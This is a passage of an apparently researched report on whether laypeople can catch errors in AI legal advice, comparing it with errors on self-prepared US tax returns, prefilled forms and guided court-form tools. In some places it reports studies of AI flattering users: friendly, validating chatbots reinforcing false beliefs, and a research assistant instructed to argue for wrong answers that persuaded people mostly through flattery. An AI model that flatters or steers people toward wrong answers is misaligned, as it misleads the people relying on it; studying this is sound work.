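Some users had a solicitor and wanted a second opinion. One asked the chatbot to put a solicitor's email into "normal person language". Others wanted to know whether their solicitor's conduct was normal or gave them grounds for a complaint. Translating an email can help a client supervise a lawyer by letting the client ask better questions. Using the chatbot to judge the lawyer's conduct is riskier, as Dela Torre's case suggests, because it has only the client's account.

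Users also looked for reassurance. One described a possible medical negligence claim and asked whether the chatbot agreed with their view. JUSTICE cites evidence that training chatbots to be friendly and validating makes them more likely to make mistakes and reinforce false beliefs.

JUSTICE did not grade the chatbots' replies, so the survey cannot show how many of these people got bad advice. Only 6% of chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone. The rest also used sources such as family, search engines and government websites. Some of these could expose a mistake, but people who use several sources don't necessarily check one against another.

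### Willingness to act on AI advice

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025), in *Objection Overruled!*, ran three experiments on how laypeople in the UK respond to legal advice from AI. They wrote 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real ones from Reddit. Both specialist lawyers and ChatGPT (using GPT-4o) answered every question. Each participant saw one answer to each question, half from the lawyers and half from ChatGPT.

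In the first experiment, 100 people rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice, using a nine-point scale. Those who did not know its source gave ChatGPT's answers an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. Those who knew the source rated the two almost the same, at 7.42 and 7.30. The second experiment repeated the test on 78 people who did not know the source, and they again rated ChatGPT higher, at 7.08 to 6.82. The differences are small, and people said they would feel fairly confident acting on either kind of advice.

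ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers' but used more complex language, which some people may have taken for expertise. The lawyers may also have sounded less certain, since lawyers tend to hedge.

In the third experiment, 110 people tried to tell which answers came from a lawyer. They did better than chance, but not well. Given one answer of each kind, a typical participant would rate the lawyer's as more lawyer-like about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

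These results don't show that people fall for bad AI advice, because Schneiders and colleagues did not plant any errors or assess whether the advice was accurate. If ChatGPT's answers were better, people were right to prefer them. Telling who wrote an answer is also a different skill from telling whether it is correct.

Some of the answers do suggest what can go wrong, though. One homeowner asked about a council that had refused permission for a metal fence and insisted on timber. The lawyer replied that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, and that its material does not matter unless the property is listed or in a protected area. ChatGPT advised the homeowner to comply with the council. If the lawyer was right, a homeowner who followed ChatGPT's advice could have given up a fence they were entitled to build. Someone who saw only ChatGPT's answer would have had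 no way to know this.

Warnings do not seem to change people's trust much. *Beyond a Reasonable Doubt?* (2025), a Princeton student's thesis, describes an experiment with more than 900 people, 21% of whom had already used a chatbot for legal advice. The vast majority of those users had found the advice credible and acted on it. Participants saw a warning, a marketing claim about AI's performance on the bar exam, or neither, assigned at random, and then discussed a legal problem with a chatbot. The warnings, modelled on those of real chatbots, did not significantly reduce trust. Stronger wording may have helped a little, but the result was inconclusive.

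### How people check

Owens and colleagues studied 153 accounts that Reddit users posted between January 2023 and January 2026 about using AI for their own legal problems. Most had used it to draft documents. In 17.3% of the accounts, the user described verifying the AI's work independently, for instance by consulting an official source, a professional or another model. In 19.6%, the user asked other people on Reddit to assess the advice while there was still time to change course.

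Most accounts mention neither kind of check, but people do not list everything they did in a Reddit post, and some may have looked up a statute without mentioning it. Owens and colleagues therefore treat their figure for unchecked use as an upper limit. People who post on Reddit may also differ from people who use a chatbot privately, and the posts could not reveal mistakes that users never discovered.

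Reddit users are themselves uneven checkers. In the legal forums, about two-thirds of replies discussed the substance of the problem, but posts averaged only 2.5 replies. Posts in technology forums averaged 38.4 replies, but only 11% of those discussed the substance. A user may therefore get no careful answer in a legal forum, or get encouragement in a technology forum from people who know no more law than they do.

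Among the accounts that described a clear result, good results outnumbered bad ones by about 20 to 1. But people probably prefer to post about their wins, and they can win with a bad legal argument. Users reported that a letter that looked like a lawyer's made landlords and employers take them seriously, and one landlord waived a fee within minutes. Half of the users facing another person who had no lawyer reported a good result, compared with about a quarter of those whose opponent had one. Lawyers are more likely to spot a weak argument, though disputes against them are probably harder in other ways too.

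In 9.8% of the accounts, users had compared several models. One user described making them "argue with each other". Comparing models is better than nothing, but agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose, using invented numbers, two chatbots each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 64% of questions and both are wrong on 4%. When they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64 ÷ 68).

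Now suppose the chatbots share most of their mistakes, and both are wrong on 15% of questions. Each is wrong alone on another 5%, and both are right on the remaining 75%. When they agree, they are right 83% of the time (75 ÷ 90), barely better than either chatbot on its own, which is right 80% of the time.

Real chatbots share some mistakes. In the Indian test, all three struggled with the changes to the statute. A user is also likely to paste the same question into each chatbot, leaving out the same fact each time. Disagreement is more useful than agreement because at least one chatbot must be wrong, and the user then knows which point to look up or take to legal aid.

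### Confidence without feedback

People who use AI may do better and still misjudge how well they have done. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), which summarises this study and a second one with 452 people, reports that participants in the first scored about 3 points above the norm for people without AI but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. The people who do worst on a test usually overestimate themselves the most. With AI, this pattern weakened or disappeared, and many stronger performers were overconfident too.

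People who knew more about AI tended to be more confident in their own performance and less accurate in judging it, according to WBUR (2026). They may have understood how the technology worked without knowing which of its answers were wrong.

The LSAT requires no knowledge of the law, and the models have improved a great deal since. Ku (2026) reports in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* that a model answered an entire test without a mistake. Someone who copied that model's answers and expected a perfect score would be well calibrated without checking anything. Overconfidence remains a danger on the legal questions that models still get wrong, and users don't know which those are.

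*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI. The researchers had instructed the AI to argue for the right answer every time with some participants and for the wrong answer every time with others.

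When participants were told the correct answer after each conversation, they quickly learned which assistant to trust. They went along with the one that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they apparently learned nothing about which kind of assistant they were talking to, and the one that was always wrong persuaded them more often (48% of the time) than the one that was always right (38%). Flattery was the tactic most often associated with successful persuasion.

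Ordinary chatbots are not designed to argue for wrong answers, so these figures are weak evidence of how often real users are misled. The importance of feedback is more worrying for legal use, because a tenant may learn only at the hearing that a defence has failed, and may not find out why. A tenant who wins may credit the chatbot's argument even if the judge ignored it. Few people go through enough lawsuits to learn which advice to trust.

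### What happens when researchers plant errors

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often laypeople notice errors planted in advice on a real or simulated legal dispute. The closest experiment concerns people who report illegal posts on social media.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, showed 450 people in Germany a feed of 12 posts, two of which broke German criminal law. Participants had to report the illegal posts and choose the provision that each one broke, such as the ban on inciting hatred. For 150 of them, an AI assistant highlighted one provision and gave a short reason for it. The assistant was right about one of the illegal posts and, by design, wrong about the other. (Another group saw arguments for and against several provisions, and resisted the AI's errors better.)

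When the AI's single suggestion was right, 86.7% of people chose the correct provision, compared with 46.0% when it was wrong. People therefore rejected at least 46% of the wrong suggestions, and probably somewhat more, since some may have rejected the suggestion but picked another wrong provision. This is much better than blind acceptance. They had the most trouble with near misses, such as the provision on inciting crime for a post that incited hatred, and did much better when the suggestion was irrelevant. This fits the worry that the errors better models still make will be the hardest to catch.

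The formula for checking shows when this performance would do any good. These people corrected 46% of the AI's errors, but they also replaced 13.3% of its correct suggestions with wrong ones. They therefore reduce errors only if

0.46 × *e* > 0.133 × (1 − *e*)

which means that the AI has to be wrong more than about 22% of the time. In the experiment it was wrong half the time, so checking helped. If it had been wrong only 10% of the time and people had behaved in the same way, they would have missed errors in 5.4% of cases and introduced new ones in 12.0%. The total error rate would have been about 17%, compared with 10% for the AI alone.

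People might defer more to an assistant that is usually right, and would then fix fewer of its errors and introduce fewer of their own. The results of Jones and colleagues suggest that people would need feedback to notice how reliable the assistant was. The task also differs from a lawsuit in that participants chose from a list of provisions, the case was not their own, and they could earn a bonus of at most £2. A tenant would have more reason to check carefully, but would also have to notice defences and facts that nobody had listed.

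Expertise helps people resist wrong advice, but perhaps less than expected. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of a general online panel on decisions about teaching. When the AI showed a wrong label, the panel members answered wrongly 75.5% of the time and the tutors 66.0%. People who saw no AI suggestion made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions, so the wrong advice misled some people who would otherwise have been right. If law is similar, lawyers will catch more of AI's errors than their clients would, but will still miss many.

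### A comparison from medicine

A medical trial tested how well laypeople can use what a model knows. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,300 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. When the models worked alone from the full descriptions, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a group who used whatever they normally would at home. Users often told the model only some of the symptoms. When the model did mention the right condition, users often left it out of their own answer, in some cases because they could not pick it out from several suggestions. The models date from 2024, and participants were acting out a scenario instead of describing their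 own symptoms. But a tenant using a legal chatbot also has to give it the right facts and recognise the right advice, and could fail at either step even if the chatbot knew the law perfectly.

### Better questions and franker models

Optimists can reply that these studies test people at an early stage. They argue that users learn to ask better questions and that newer models express uncertainty more often. Both claims have some support, though little of it comes from legal problems.

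*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults for Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Most knew that AI makes mistakes, and many said they checked its output, for example against other websites. This makes it more likely that some of the silent Reddit users had checked too. But people tend to overstate good habits in surveys, and those who do check may still miss an error.

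Repeated prompting can also help. A public defender quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* asked ChatGPT for a section of Washington State's code and got a wrong answer, but reached the right one fairly quickly by "babysitting it". The defender knew that the first answer was wrong, which a layperson would find hard to tell. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an account of the study by Fernandes and colleagues, warns that stopping after one prompt limits ChatGPT's usefulness more than users realise. Some of the Reddit users prompted the AI repeatedly to bring out errors and inconsistencies. None of these studies followed the same people over time, so they do not show that laypeople get better at this with practice.

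There is better evidence that some newer models more often decline to answer instead of guessing. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two of the company's small models on a test of obscure facts. The older o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52% and got 26% wrong. But progress has not been steady. Lou and Shin cite research by Kirichenko and colleagues (2025), who found that training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining to answer questions that had no proper answer. In law, GPT-5.2 still gave confident wrong verdicts in 4 of the 60 Indian cases.

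An admission of doubt is probably more likely to help if it is specific. The warnings in the Princeton experiment were general, and people mostly ignored them. If a chatbot tells a tenant, "This defence works only if your notice was for unpaid rent," the tenant can check the notice, which they probably have at home.

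## Errors in tax returns that people prepare themselves with software

Few experiments show how well laypeople catch errors in legal work, but tax returns offer a much larger record. By mid-April 2025, Americans had electronically filed 63.7 million self-prepared returns that year, according to Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Review of the 2025 Filing Season* (2025). Most of them use programs such as TurboTax, which ask questions, choose the forms and do the sums, much as a guided interview does for a court form. The user then looks over the result and signs it. People have prepared returns this way for decades, and the US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), audits a random sample of returns to measure how many are wrong, which no court does for the answers tenants file in eviction cases.

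### Who pays for a mistake, and who finds it

The taxpayer signs the return under penalty of perjury and owes any tax it leaves out, whoever or whatever prepared it. GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2026), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, notes that when a preparer understates someone's tax, the taxpayer may face an adjustment and penalties. The IRS can waive a penalty for a reasonable mistake, but the taxpayer still owes the tax.

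The IRS finds errors in three main ways. Its computers check each return on arrival for arithmetic mistakes, invalid Social Security numbers and similar problems. It compares returns with the wages and interest that employers and banks report. Its auditors examine some returns in detail, though fewer than one in a hundred in a typical recent year.

The checks that the IRS runs when returns arrive catch little of the excess that people claim through the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers that is larger for people with children. Leibel (2014), in *Taxpayer Compliance and Sources of Error for the Earned Income Tax Credit*, used the IRS's random audits to study these claims. Between 42% and 49% of the returns that claimed the credit in 2006 and 2007 claimed too much, depending on what one assumes about people who did not respond to the audit. Errors that the IRS had corrected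 while processing the returns made up only about 3% of the excess.

### Right sums, wrong category

Tax software nearly eliminates arithmetic mistakes. It does much less to prevent users from entering wrong facts, leaving facts out, or putting facts in the wrong legal category.

Missing facts are common. Among returns where auditors could identify what was wrong with the earned income credit claim, two-thirds misreported income. Software can import a wage statement from an employer, but the user has to enter cash tips. Self-employed people, who have to report their own takings and expenses, overclaim more of the credit. According to GAO's *Refundable Tax Credits*, 40% of the earned income credit claimed on returns with self-employment income was excessive, compared with 24% on other returns.

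Mistakes about which category a person falls into are less common but more expensive. Leibel found mistakes about which children count on only 30% of the faulty returns with a known error, but these mistakes by themselves accounted for just over half of all the money overclaimed. Roughly three-quarters of the children auditors knew were wrongly claimed had not lived with the taxpayer for more than half the year. Five percent of claimants were married people who should have filed separately from their spouse and did not qualify for the credit. Many of them had filed as head of household, a category mostly for unmarried people, perhaps because they had separated and no longer thought of themselves as married.

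Reporting income in the wrong category can also cost the taxpayer money. An employee pays 7.65% of wages towards Social Security and Medicare, and a self-employed person pays about twice that. If an employer wrongly treats a worker as self-employed and sends the form for self-employment income, the worker will probably copy it into the software, which will then correctly calculate the higher tax. The worker may never learn that the employer should have paid half.

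Suppose a single mother earned $20,000 in wages in 2025. Her younger child lives with her, and her older son lives with his father and stays with her on weekends. Weekends come to about 104 nights, well short of half the year, so only the younger child counts toward the earned income credit. At her income, the credit for one child is $4,328.

The software asks how many months each child lived with her. She thinks of her flat as her son's home too, so she enters 12 for both. The software correctly looks up the credit for two children, which is $7,152, so she claims $2,824 too much. The same answer raises the refundable part of the child tax credit from $1,700 to $2,625. The arithmetic on the return is all correct, but her refund is $3,749 too high.

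Her answers don't conflict, so the software accepts them. The IRS may notice if the boy's father claims him too, but GAO reports that the agency has little outside data to check where a child lives. The mother could reread the whole return and find the names, wages and totals all correct. To catch the mistake, she would have to know that "lived with you" has a legal meaning and then count the nights. She would probably have given the right answer if the program had asked how many nights the boy slept at her flat.

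Changing the law can prevent some of these errors more reliably than better software. Before 2002, if two relatives in a household could both claim a child, only the one with the higher income was entitled to the credit. Mistakes about this rule caused 17% of the money overclaimed in 1999. Congress then let the relatives decide between themselves, and by 2006–08 the share had fallen to 1–2%. This is good evidence for simplifying court procedures instead of helping people cope with them, as some reformers propose. Such reforms are fragile, however, and Congress took away most of the relatives' choice from 2009.

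### Whether professionals do better

Paying someone to prepare a return does not seem to help much on average, which suggests that a lack of legal knowledge is not the main cause of these mistakes. GAO's *Paid Tax Return Preparers* (2014) used random audits of returns for 2006 to 2009, and estimated that 60% of professionally prepared returns had an error that changed the tax or refund, compared with 50% of self-prepared ones. The typical amount owed was also larger for professionally prepared returns, at $354 compared with $169.

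Professionals get harder cases, however. In 2011, people used a paid preparer for 41% of returns on the simplest form and 63% of those on the full one. An invented example shows how this could produce the whole gap in GAO's error rates. Suppose 40% of simple returns and 70% of complex ones contain an error, whoever prepares them. If two-thirds of self-prepared returns are simple, their overall error rate will be 50%. If only one-third of professionally prepared returns are simple, theirs will be 60%, and these are the rates GAO found. GAO could not measure how much of the real gap comes from complexity. Preparers also depend on what clients tell them, so some of the errors were the clients' fault.

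Comparing people who claim the same credit removes part of the problem. GAO's later report made this comparison using audits for 2009 to 2011. The table shows how much of the money claimed was excessive.

| Who prepared the return | Earned income credit | Child tax credit | College tuition credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taxpayer | 27.5% | 9.8% | 22.6% |
| Paid preparer without a credential | 33.6% | 17.0% | 44.5% |
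| Certified public accountant | 27.7% | 5.1% | 11.5% |
| Volunteer at an IRS-sponsored site | 15.9% | 8.3% | 14.6% |

Accountants' clients overclaimed about half as much as self-preparers on the child and tuition credits, but no less on the earned income credit. Differences between the two groups of taxpayers may explain much of this pattern. The child tax credit goes to many better-off families, and those who can afford an accountant may have simple claims to it. The earned income credit goes only to people on low incomes, so accountants' clients who claim it probably differ less from other claimants. Leibel, using slightly older audits, also found no statistically significant difference on that credit between self-prepared returns and those by paid preparers of all kinds.

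Undercover visits remove differences between clients, because every preparer hears the same story. In 2014 GAO's investigators took one of two invented cases to 19 offices of tax preparation chains in one city. Only two offices got the refund right. Eighteen of the 19 preparers chose correctly between the standard deduction and itemised expenses, a choice that a computer can make by comparing two sums. But 12 left out cash tips or other side income. In the case of a waitress whose older child stayed with her only at weekends, three of ten preparers wrongly claimed both children, one of them after asking how much time the child spent with her and consulting the office manager.

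Some of these errors were deliberate. Two preparers calculated the refund with and without the side income, then left the income out. Thirteen refunds were too high by $100 or more, and none was too low by more than $52. A customer who chose the office with the largest refund would have chosen one of the least accurate preparers.

Nineteen visits in one city cannot represent the industry, but a recent test had similar results. Leddy's *New Report Fuels Calls to Regulate Uncredentialed Tax Preparers* describes how testers for the Center for Taxpayer Rights, an advocacy group, visited preparers without credentials in six states and obtained 25 returns. Nine of 11 returns were wrong in a case about unmarried parents who each claimed a child, and all eight were wrong in a case about a self-employed person with cash income. The preparers "routinely failed to ask the relevant questions" about household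 and income, according to The Tax Adviser's *Uncredentialed tax preparer errors included fictitious deductions, review shows*.

In most US states anyone can prepare tax returns for money, so "professional" may mean very little. Oregon has required preparers to train and pass a test since the 1970s. GAO found that the odds of a paid return being accurate were 72% higher there than for a comparable return elsewhere. California has looser rules, and its paid returns were not more accurate than those elsewhere. Neither result proves what effect the rules had, but Oregon's suggests that training could help.

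IRS-trained volunteers at free tax sites have the best record. In 2025, IRS reviewers judged 127 of 133 volunteer-prepared returns accurate, or about 96% after weighting, according to the IRS's *Quality Statistical Sample Review Results for SPEC Partners and Employees* (2025). The reviewers had planned to check 330 returns, but travel cuts stopped many visits. In 2010, TIGTA, the US Treasury's inspector for tax, sent auditors undercover to volunteer sites, which prepared 90% of their 39 returns correctly, up from 59% in an earlier test. But TIGTA warned in *Ensuring the Quality Review Process Is Consistently Followed Remains a Problem* (2012) that the IRS's own reviews might not be reliable.

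Random audits gave less favorable results. Leibel found that 20–26% of volunteer-prepared returns claiming the earned income credit claimed too much. The audits covered different years and types of return from the quality reviews, but they also checked more thoroughly. A quality reviewer compares the return with the interview and the client's papers, while an auditor can investigate whether the child lived with the client. Volunteers' clients may also have simpler circumstances than other taxpayers. Even so, volunteers don't earn a fee from a bigger refund, and they interview every client.

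A taxpayer who distrusts the software may end up with more errors by going to a preparer without a credential, but would probably end up with fewer by going to a volunteer site. A layperson therefore needs to judge the helper as well as the draft return.

### When the return arrives already filled in

In many countries, the tax authority fills in much of the return. The taxpayer can accept or correct it before signing, as Ferlazzo (2021) explains in discussing proposals for a similar American system. Reviewing a prefilled return is closer to checking an AI's draft than using ordinary tax software is, because the figures are already there when the taxpayer first sees the form. Several experiments have tested what people do when those figures are wrong.

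*Less cheating?* (Fochmann, Müller and Overesch, 2021) reports an experiment framed as filing an annual income tax return. Participants complied better when the form was prefilled with the correct income than when it was blank. When the prefilled income was wrong, the effect depended on the direction of the error, and the benefit disappeared if the figure was too low.

In *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?*, Fonseca and Grimshaw ran a similar experiment with real British taxpayers. Prefilled figures that understated what people owed significantly reduced compliance, and they concluded that prefilling is worthwhile only with highly reliable data. Messages encouraging people to report correctly helped if they responded to what the person had entered, but not if they were fixed. In an earlier version, *Does using behavioural prompts in pre-populated tax forms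 affect compliance?* (2015), correct prefilled figures made no difference, so the advantage that Fochmann and colleagues found may not hold everywhere.

Doxey, Lawson and Stinson (2021), in *The Effects of Prefilled Tax Returns on Taxpayer Compliance*, ran two online experiments based on a US Senate proposal and found that prefilled returns could lower compliance compared with returns that people completed themselves. They explain this by the difference between acts and omissions, since many people who would not type a false number will leave one that somebody else typed.

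Prefilling sometimes reduces cheating. In *Combating overreporting of deductions in tax returns*, Fochmann, Hechtner and colleagues (2021) found that people evaded less tax when their deductions were already filled in than when the form was blank. This may be because they had to overwrite an official figure to inflate a deduction. In all these experiments, people seem to prefer leaving a figure alone to changing it.

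These studies come close to testing laypeople as overseers of a machine's legal output, but they measure willingness to correct an error more than ability to find one. Participants generally know their true income. Someone who sees $18,000 on the form, knows it should be $20,000 and signs anyway has found the error but not corrected it. This is not overreliance in the sense that a tenant over-relies on a chatbot by believing its bad advice.

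A natural experiment in Finland is more informative about attention. In *Prefilled Income Tax Returns and Tax Compliance*, Kotakorpi and Laamanen studied taxpayers who began receiving partly prefilled returns. These taxpayers then reported less income of their own accord, which could be dishonesty. But they also claimed fewer of the deductions that were not on the form, which could only raise their tax. Some of the lost deductions may have been invalid. A simpler explanation for the rest is that people looked at what was on the form and thought less about what was missing.

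People therefore probably correct errors in their favour less often than errors against them, at least when they can see both. American audits suggest the same, though they do not separate prefilled, imported and typed figures. In 2009–11, 41% of returns claiming the earned income credit claimed too much, and 6.5% claimed too little. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it omits people who wrongly think they do not qualify and so never claim the credit. GAO estimates that just under 15% of eligible people did not claim it.

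Most errors in an eviction answer hurt the tenant who signs it, so tenants should be more willing than taxpayers to correct the errors they notice. But a tenant may be tempted to leave in an error that helps. For example, an AI might write that the tenant reported a broken heater in writing when the tenant only phoned. If the tenant leaves that sentence in, the landlord's lawyer will ask for a letter that doesn't exist.

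### Official tools that simplify the law

Taxpayers who are unsure of a rule can use the IRS's online tools, which work through a question in steps, or ask IRS staff, who must use a similar program to answer questions about tax law. CPA Practice Advisor's *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers* reports that the Treasury inspector's testers got incomplete or inaccurate answers in 19 instances. In these brief conversations, often with a greeter at the door, the employee had not gone through all the program's prompts.

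The problem remains even when every question is answered, because official guidance has to leave things out to be readable. The law professors Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky use the term "simplexity" for guidance that presents complicated law as simple without showing what it has omitted. For example, a tool might say that a parent can claim a credit only if the child lives with them for more than half the year. The law usually counts time away at boarding school as time at home, so a parent who took the short version literally could give up a credit worth thousands of dollars. A parent who followed a simplified answer that was too generous would still owe the unpaid tax, because informal guidance of this kind does not bind the IRS.

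Simplified guidance helps many people, but when a taxpayer checks a chatbot's answer against an official page, the two may agree because both omit the same exception.

### AI and the tax return

In a survey by the software company Adobe, 26% of American workers planned to use AI to help file their taxes in 2026, up from 11% a year earlier. *If You Plan to Use ChatGPT or Claude to File Your Taxes* (Shibu, 2026) reports both this survey and a study from Loyola University Chicago in which chatbots got a simple tax question wrong two-thirds of the time.

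Early chatbots made the kind of arithmetic errors that tax software had nearly eliminated. *TaxCalcBench* (2025), a test by the tax software company Column Tax, gave models all the information for 51 fairly simple returns. The best models of the time calculated fewer than a third of them correctly. The models used the wrong tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged eligibility. In March 2026 The New York Times gave eight invented cases to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The chatbots' figures for the refund or tax owed were wrong by more than $2,000 on average, according to *A word to the wise* (2026), The Star's reprint of the article.

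Free versions could also be very inaccurate. A personal finance blog, The Finance Buff, asked four free chatbots about a retired person's 2026 tax. ChatGPT answered $325, but the correct figure was about $1,640. In Britain, Which? found that Copilot and Google's AI summaries gave capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024.

Better models have come out since these tests. A more direct way to fix the arithmetic is to have a language model work out what the law says and an ordinary program do the calculation. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, combined a model with a rule-based solver and judged the approach economically promising, even after including the estimated cost of penalties for its mistakes. *Law And Order* (2026) uses newer models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, to translate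 tax forms and instructions into a program to run on each return. This should bring AI up to the standard of existing tax software, which already does the arithmetic correctly.

A benchmark that supplies all the facts cannot show whether AI would have caught the mother's mistake about her son. A chatbot might do better than ordinary software here, because it could ask where he sleeps during the week and explain why that matters, but it might also do worse. NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes* put seven questions to three chatbots and found them good at questions with one clear answer. However, their answers varied when the testers repeated a question, and they made assumptions about the person asking. A chatbot that assumes both children live with their mother will make the same mistake she did, and she will have even less reason to notice it.

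Nobody appears to have published a count of filing errors caused by AI. The first returns from the 2026 surge reached the IRS only this spring, and random audits take years to produce results. GAO's 2016 report, for example, had no audit data more recent than 2011. Even the audit results may not show how many errors AI caused, unless the IRS finds out who used a chatbot and for what.

### Why a refund feels like proof

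A few days after filing, the taxpayer usually gets a message that the IRS has accepted the return, which means only that it passed the basic checks on arrival. The refund arrives some weeks later. Taxpayers can easily mistake the message and the refund for signs that the return was correct.

A rough estimate from Leibel's figures suggests that acceptance of a return is only weak evidence that it is correct. Out of 1,000 returns claiming the earned income credit, about 420 claim too much, on the lower estimate. If the checks on arrival catch 3% of these, or about 13, then 407 of the remaining 987 are still wrong, so passing the checks lowers the chance of an error only from 42% to 41%. The audits are old and the 3% is a share of money, not of returns, but the true effect would have to be many times larger for acceptance to be strong evidence that a return is correct.

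Hearing nothing later from the IRS is not much better evidence. If auditors picked 1% of returns at random and found every mistake, they would catch about four of those 407. In practice the IRS tries to pick suspicious returns, so hearing nothing is somewhat stronger evidence than it would be with random audits, but a computer may never flag a taxpayer who has an unusual family and no paperwork about it.

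Experience can then make people more confident without making them more accurate. The mother in the example gets a large refund, makes the same entry the next year, and gets another. Each refund seems to confirm that the entry was right. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people learned which AI adviser to trust only when they were told the right answers. A taxpayer who uses the same software or chatbot every spring is rarely told them.

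Errors that make taxpayers overpay are even less likely to be discovered. An auditor looking for unpaid tax has little reason to examine the return of someone who forgot a deduction. The worker whose employer wrongly treated them as self-employed could overpay for years and take each accepted return as a sign that the software was working correctly.

The IRS may eventually contact the mother. If an auditor asks for school or medical records showing where her son lived, she will have none with her address on them. If the auditor reviews all three years, she will have to repay more than $11,000, based on the 2025 figures, before any interest or penalty. That is more than half her annual wages.

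## Trials of legal tools sold or given to the public

Tax software calculates correctly because its designers worked out the rules in advance, but it cannot detect when a user has misunderstood a question. Courts and charities offer similar form-filling programs for evictions and protection orders, and companies sell chatbots that they say can do some of a lawyer's job. If narrowing the task makes legal help safer, people who use the form-filling programs should do better than people who take the same problem to a general chatbot. Nobody appears to have compared the two directly, and most evaluations of either kind report numbers of users or complaints rather than case outcomes.

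### How a guided interview works

The Tenant Power Toolkit, a free website for Californians facing eviction, is a typical guided interview. Tenant groups, lawyers and UCLA researchers launched it in July 2022. It asks the tenant fixed questions, uses the answers to decide what to ask next and which defences apply, and then fills in the state's form. Ferrer and Appel (2024), who belong to the team behind it, explain in *The Tenant Power Toolkit in 2023* that the toolkit is programmed with the rules of California's 580 local jurisdictions. A tenant can take tens of thousands of routes through the questions.

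LAist gives the example of a city with rent control for people over 65 who have lived in their building for five years. Tenants enter where they live and, if their city has this rule, their age and how long they have lived in the building. A 70-year-old who moved in six years ago meets both conditions, so the program writes the defence into the answer, even if the tenant has never heard of it.

A tenant who uses the program cannot pick the wrong form or forget a defence that the lawyers listed. The tenant doesn't have to be good at spotting these errors, because the lawyers have already prevented them for every user. The team has to update the list, adding new protections as cities pass them and removing pandemic rules as they expire.

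The program cannot check whether the tenant's facts are true or complete. If the 70-year-old enters four years because she counts from her latest lease, the program leaves out the defence without warning her. It also cannot assess whether fighting the case is wise. Tenant Power Toolkit's *Frequently Asked Questions* tells tenants that filing an answer gives them leverage and that they can still negotiate. That is probably good advice for someone who would otherwise lose by default, but in the Arizona trial, tenants who got letters about a similar website ended up owing their landlords more.

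A completed form still has to reach the court. The Toolkit's team will file it electronically for tenants in Los Angeles County who qualify for a fee waiver, and will contact them if it finds a problem. Everyone else has to print and sign the papers, have an adult outside the case post one set to the landlord's lawyer, and take two more sets to the courthouse. The fee waiver forms must go only to the court. A tenant could make a mistake here much like the one in *Barton*, where the right document was delivered the wrong way. The landlord may then send "requests for admission", which the tenant has only five days to answer. The Toolkit has a second program for those, but it tells users they will still need legal help as the case goes on.

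### When a chatbot has to choose the questions

A general chatbot has no lawyer-written list of questions, so it has to work out what to ask. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, tested how 23 chatbots handle this. They started from 65 court cases about people who gave legal help without a licence, in fields such as immigration, foreclosure and family law. For each case they wrote the client's story in the first person, followed by three requests for help that courts reserve for lawyers. In most American states, anyone may explain the law in general, but only a lawyer may apply it to a particular person's situation.

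The chatbots gave legal advice in 58.4% of 26,910 replies, as graded by a language model. The rate ranged from 20.3% for one of Meta's Llama models to 88.5% for DeepSeek R1, and newer models tended to give advice more often. Company policy may be part of the reason. In its published principles for 2023, Anthropic instructed its chatbot, Claude, to avoid seeming to give specific legal advice. In the 2026 version, Anthropic compares Claude to a friend with a lawyer's knowledge. Claude Fable 5, which came out after the change, gave advice 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5, although the two models also differ in other ways.

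About four in five replies mentioned a lawyer or legal aid, but only 61.5% clearly told the user to contact one. For most models, referrals became less common after the first message. Escher and colleagues also report that newer models refer people to lawyers less often, but the evidence is weak and the trend could be due to chance.

All these figures count advice regardless of its quality. To assess that, Escher and colleagues asked four lawyers to read ten conversations each. The lawyers found inaccurate and sometimes dangerous advice, and they also complained about questions that the chatbots never asked. After a car accident, for example, chatbots did not ask about neurological injuries, though in one lawyer's experience clients "just focus on broken bones". Homeowners who asked how to stop a sheriff's sale got suggestions such as filing for bankruptcy, even from recent models like Claude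 Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A foreclosure lawyer would have started with the homeowner's finances, because delaying the sale may be pointless unless it gives them time to do something useful, such as selling the house themselves. A homeowner who checked the chatbot's answer for errors could miss this omission, because everything the answer did say could be correct.

The sample was only forty conversations, and some came from small models much weaker than those in today's leading apps. The lawyers also had no guided interview or hurried legal aid appointment to compare them with. But the complaint about missing questions is consistent with the results of the legal consultation tests described earlier, in which models accepted the client's account instead of probing it.

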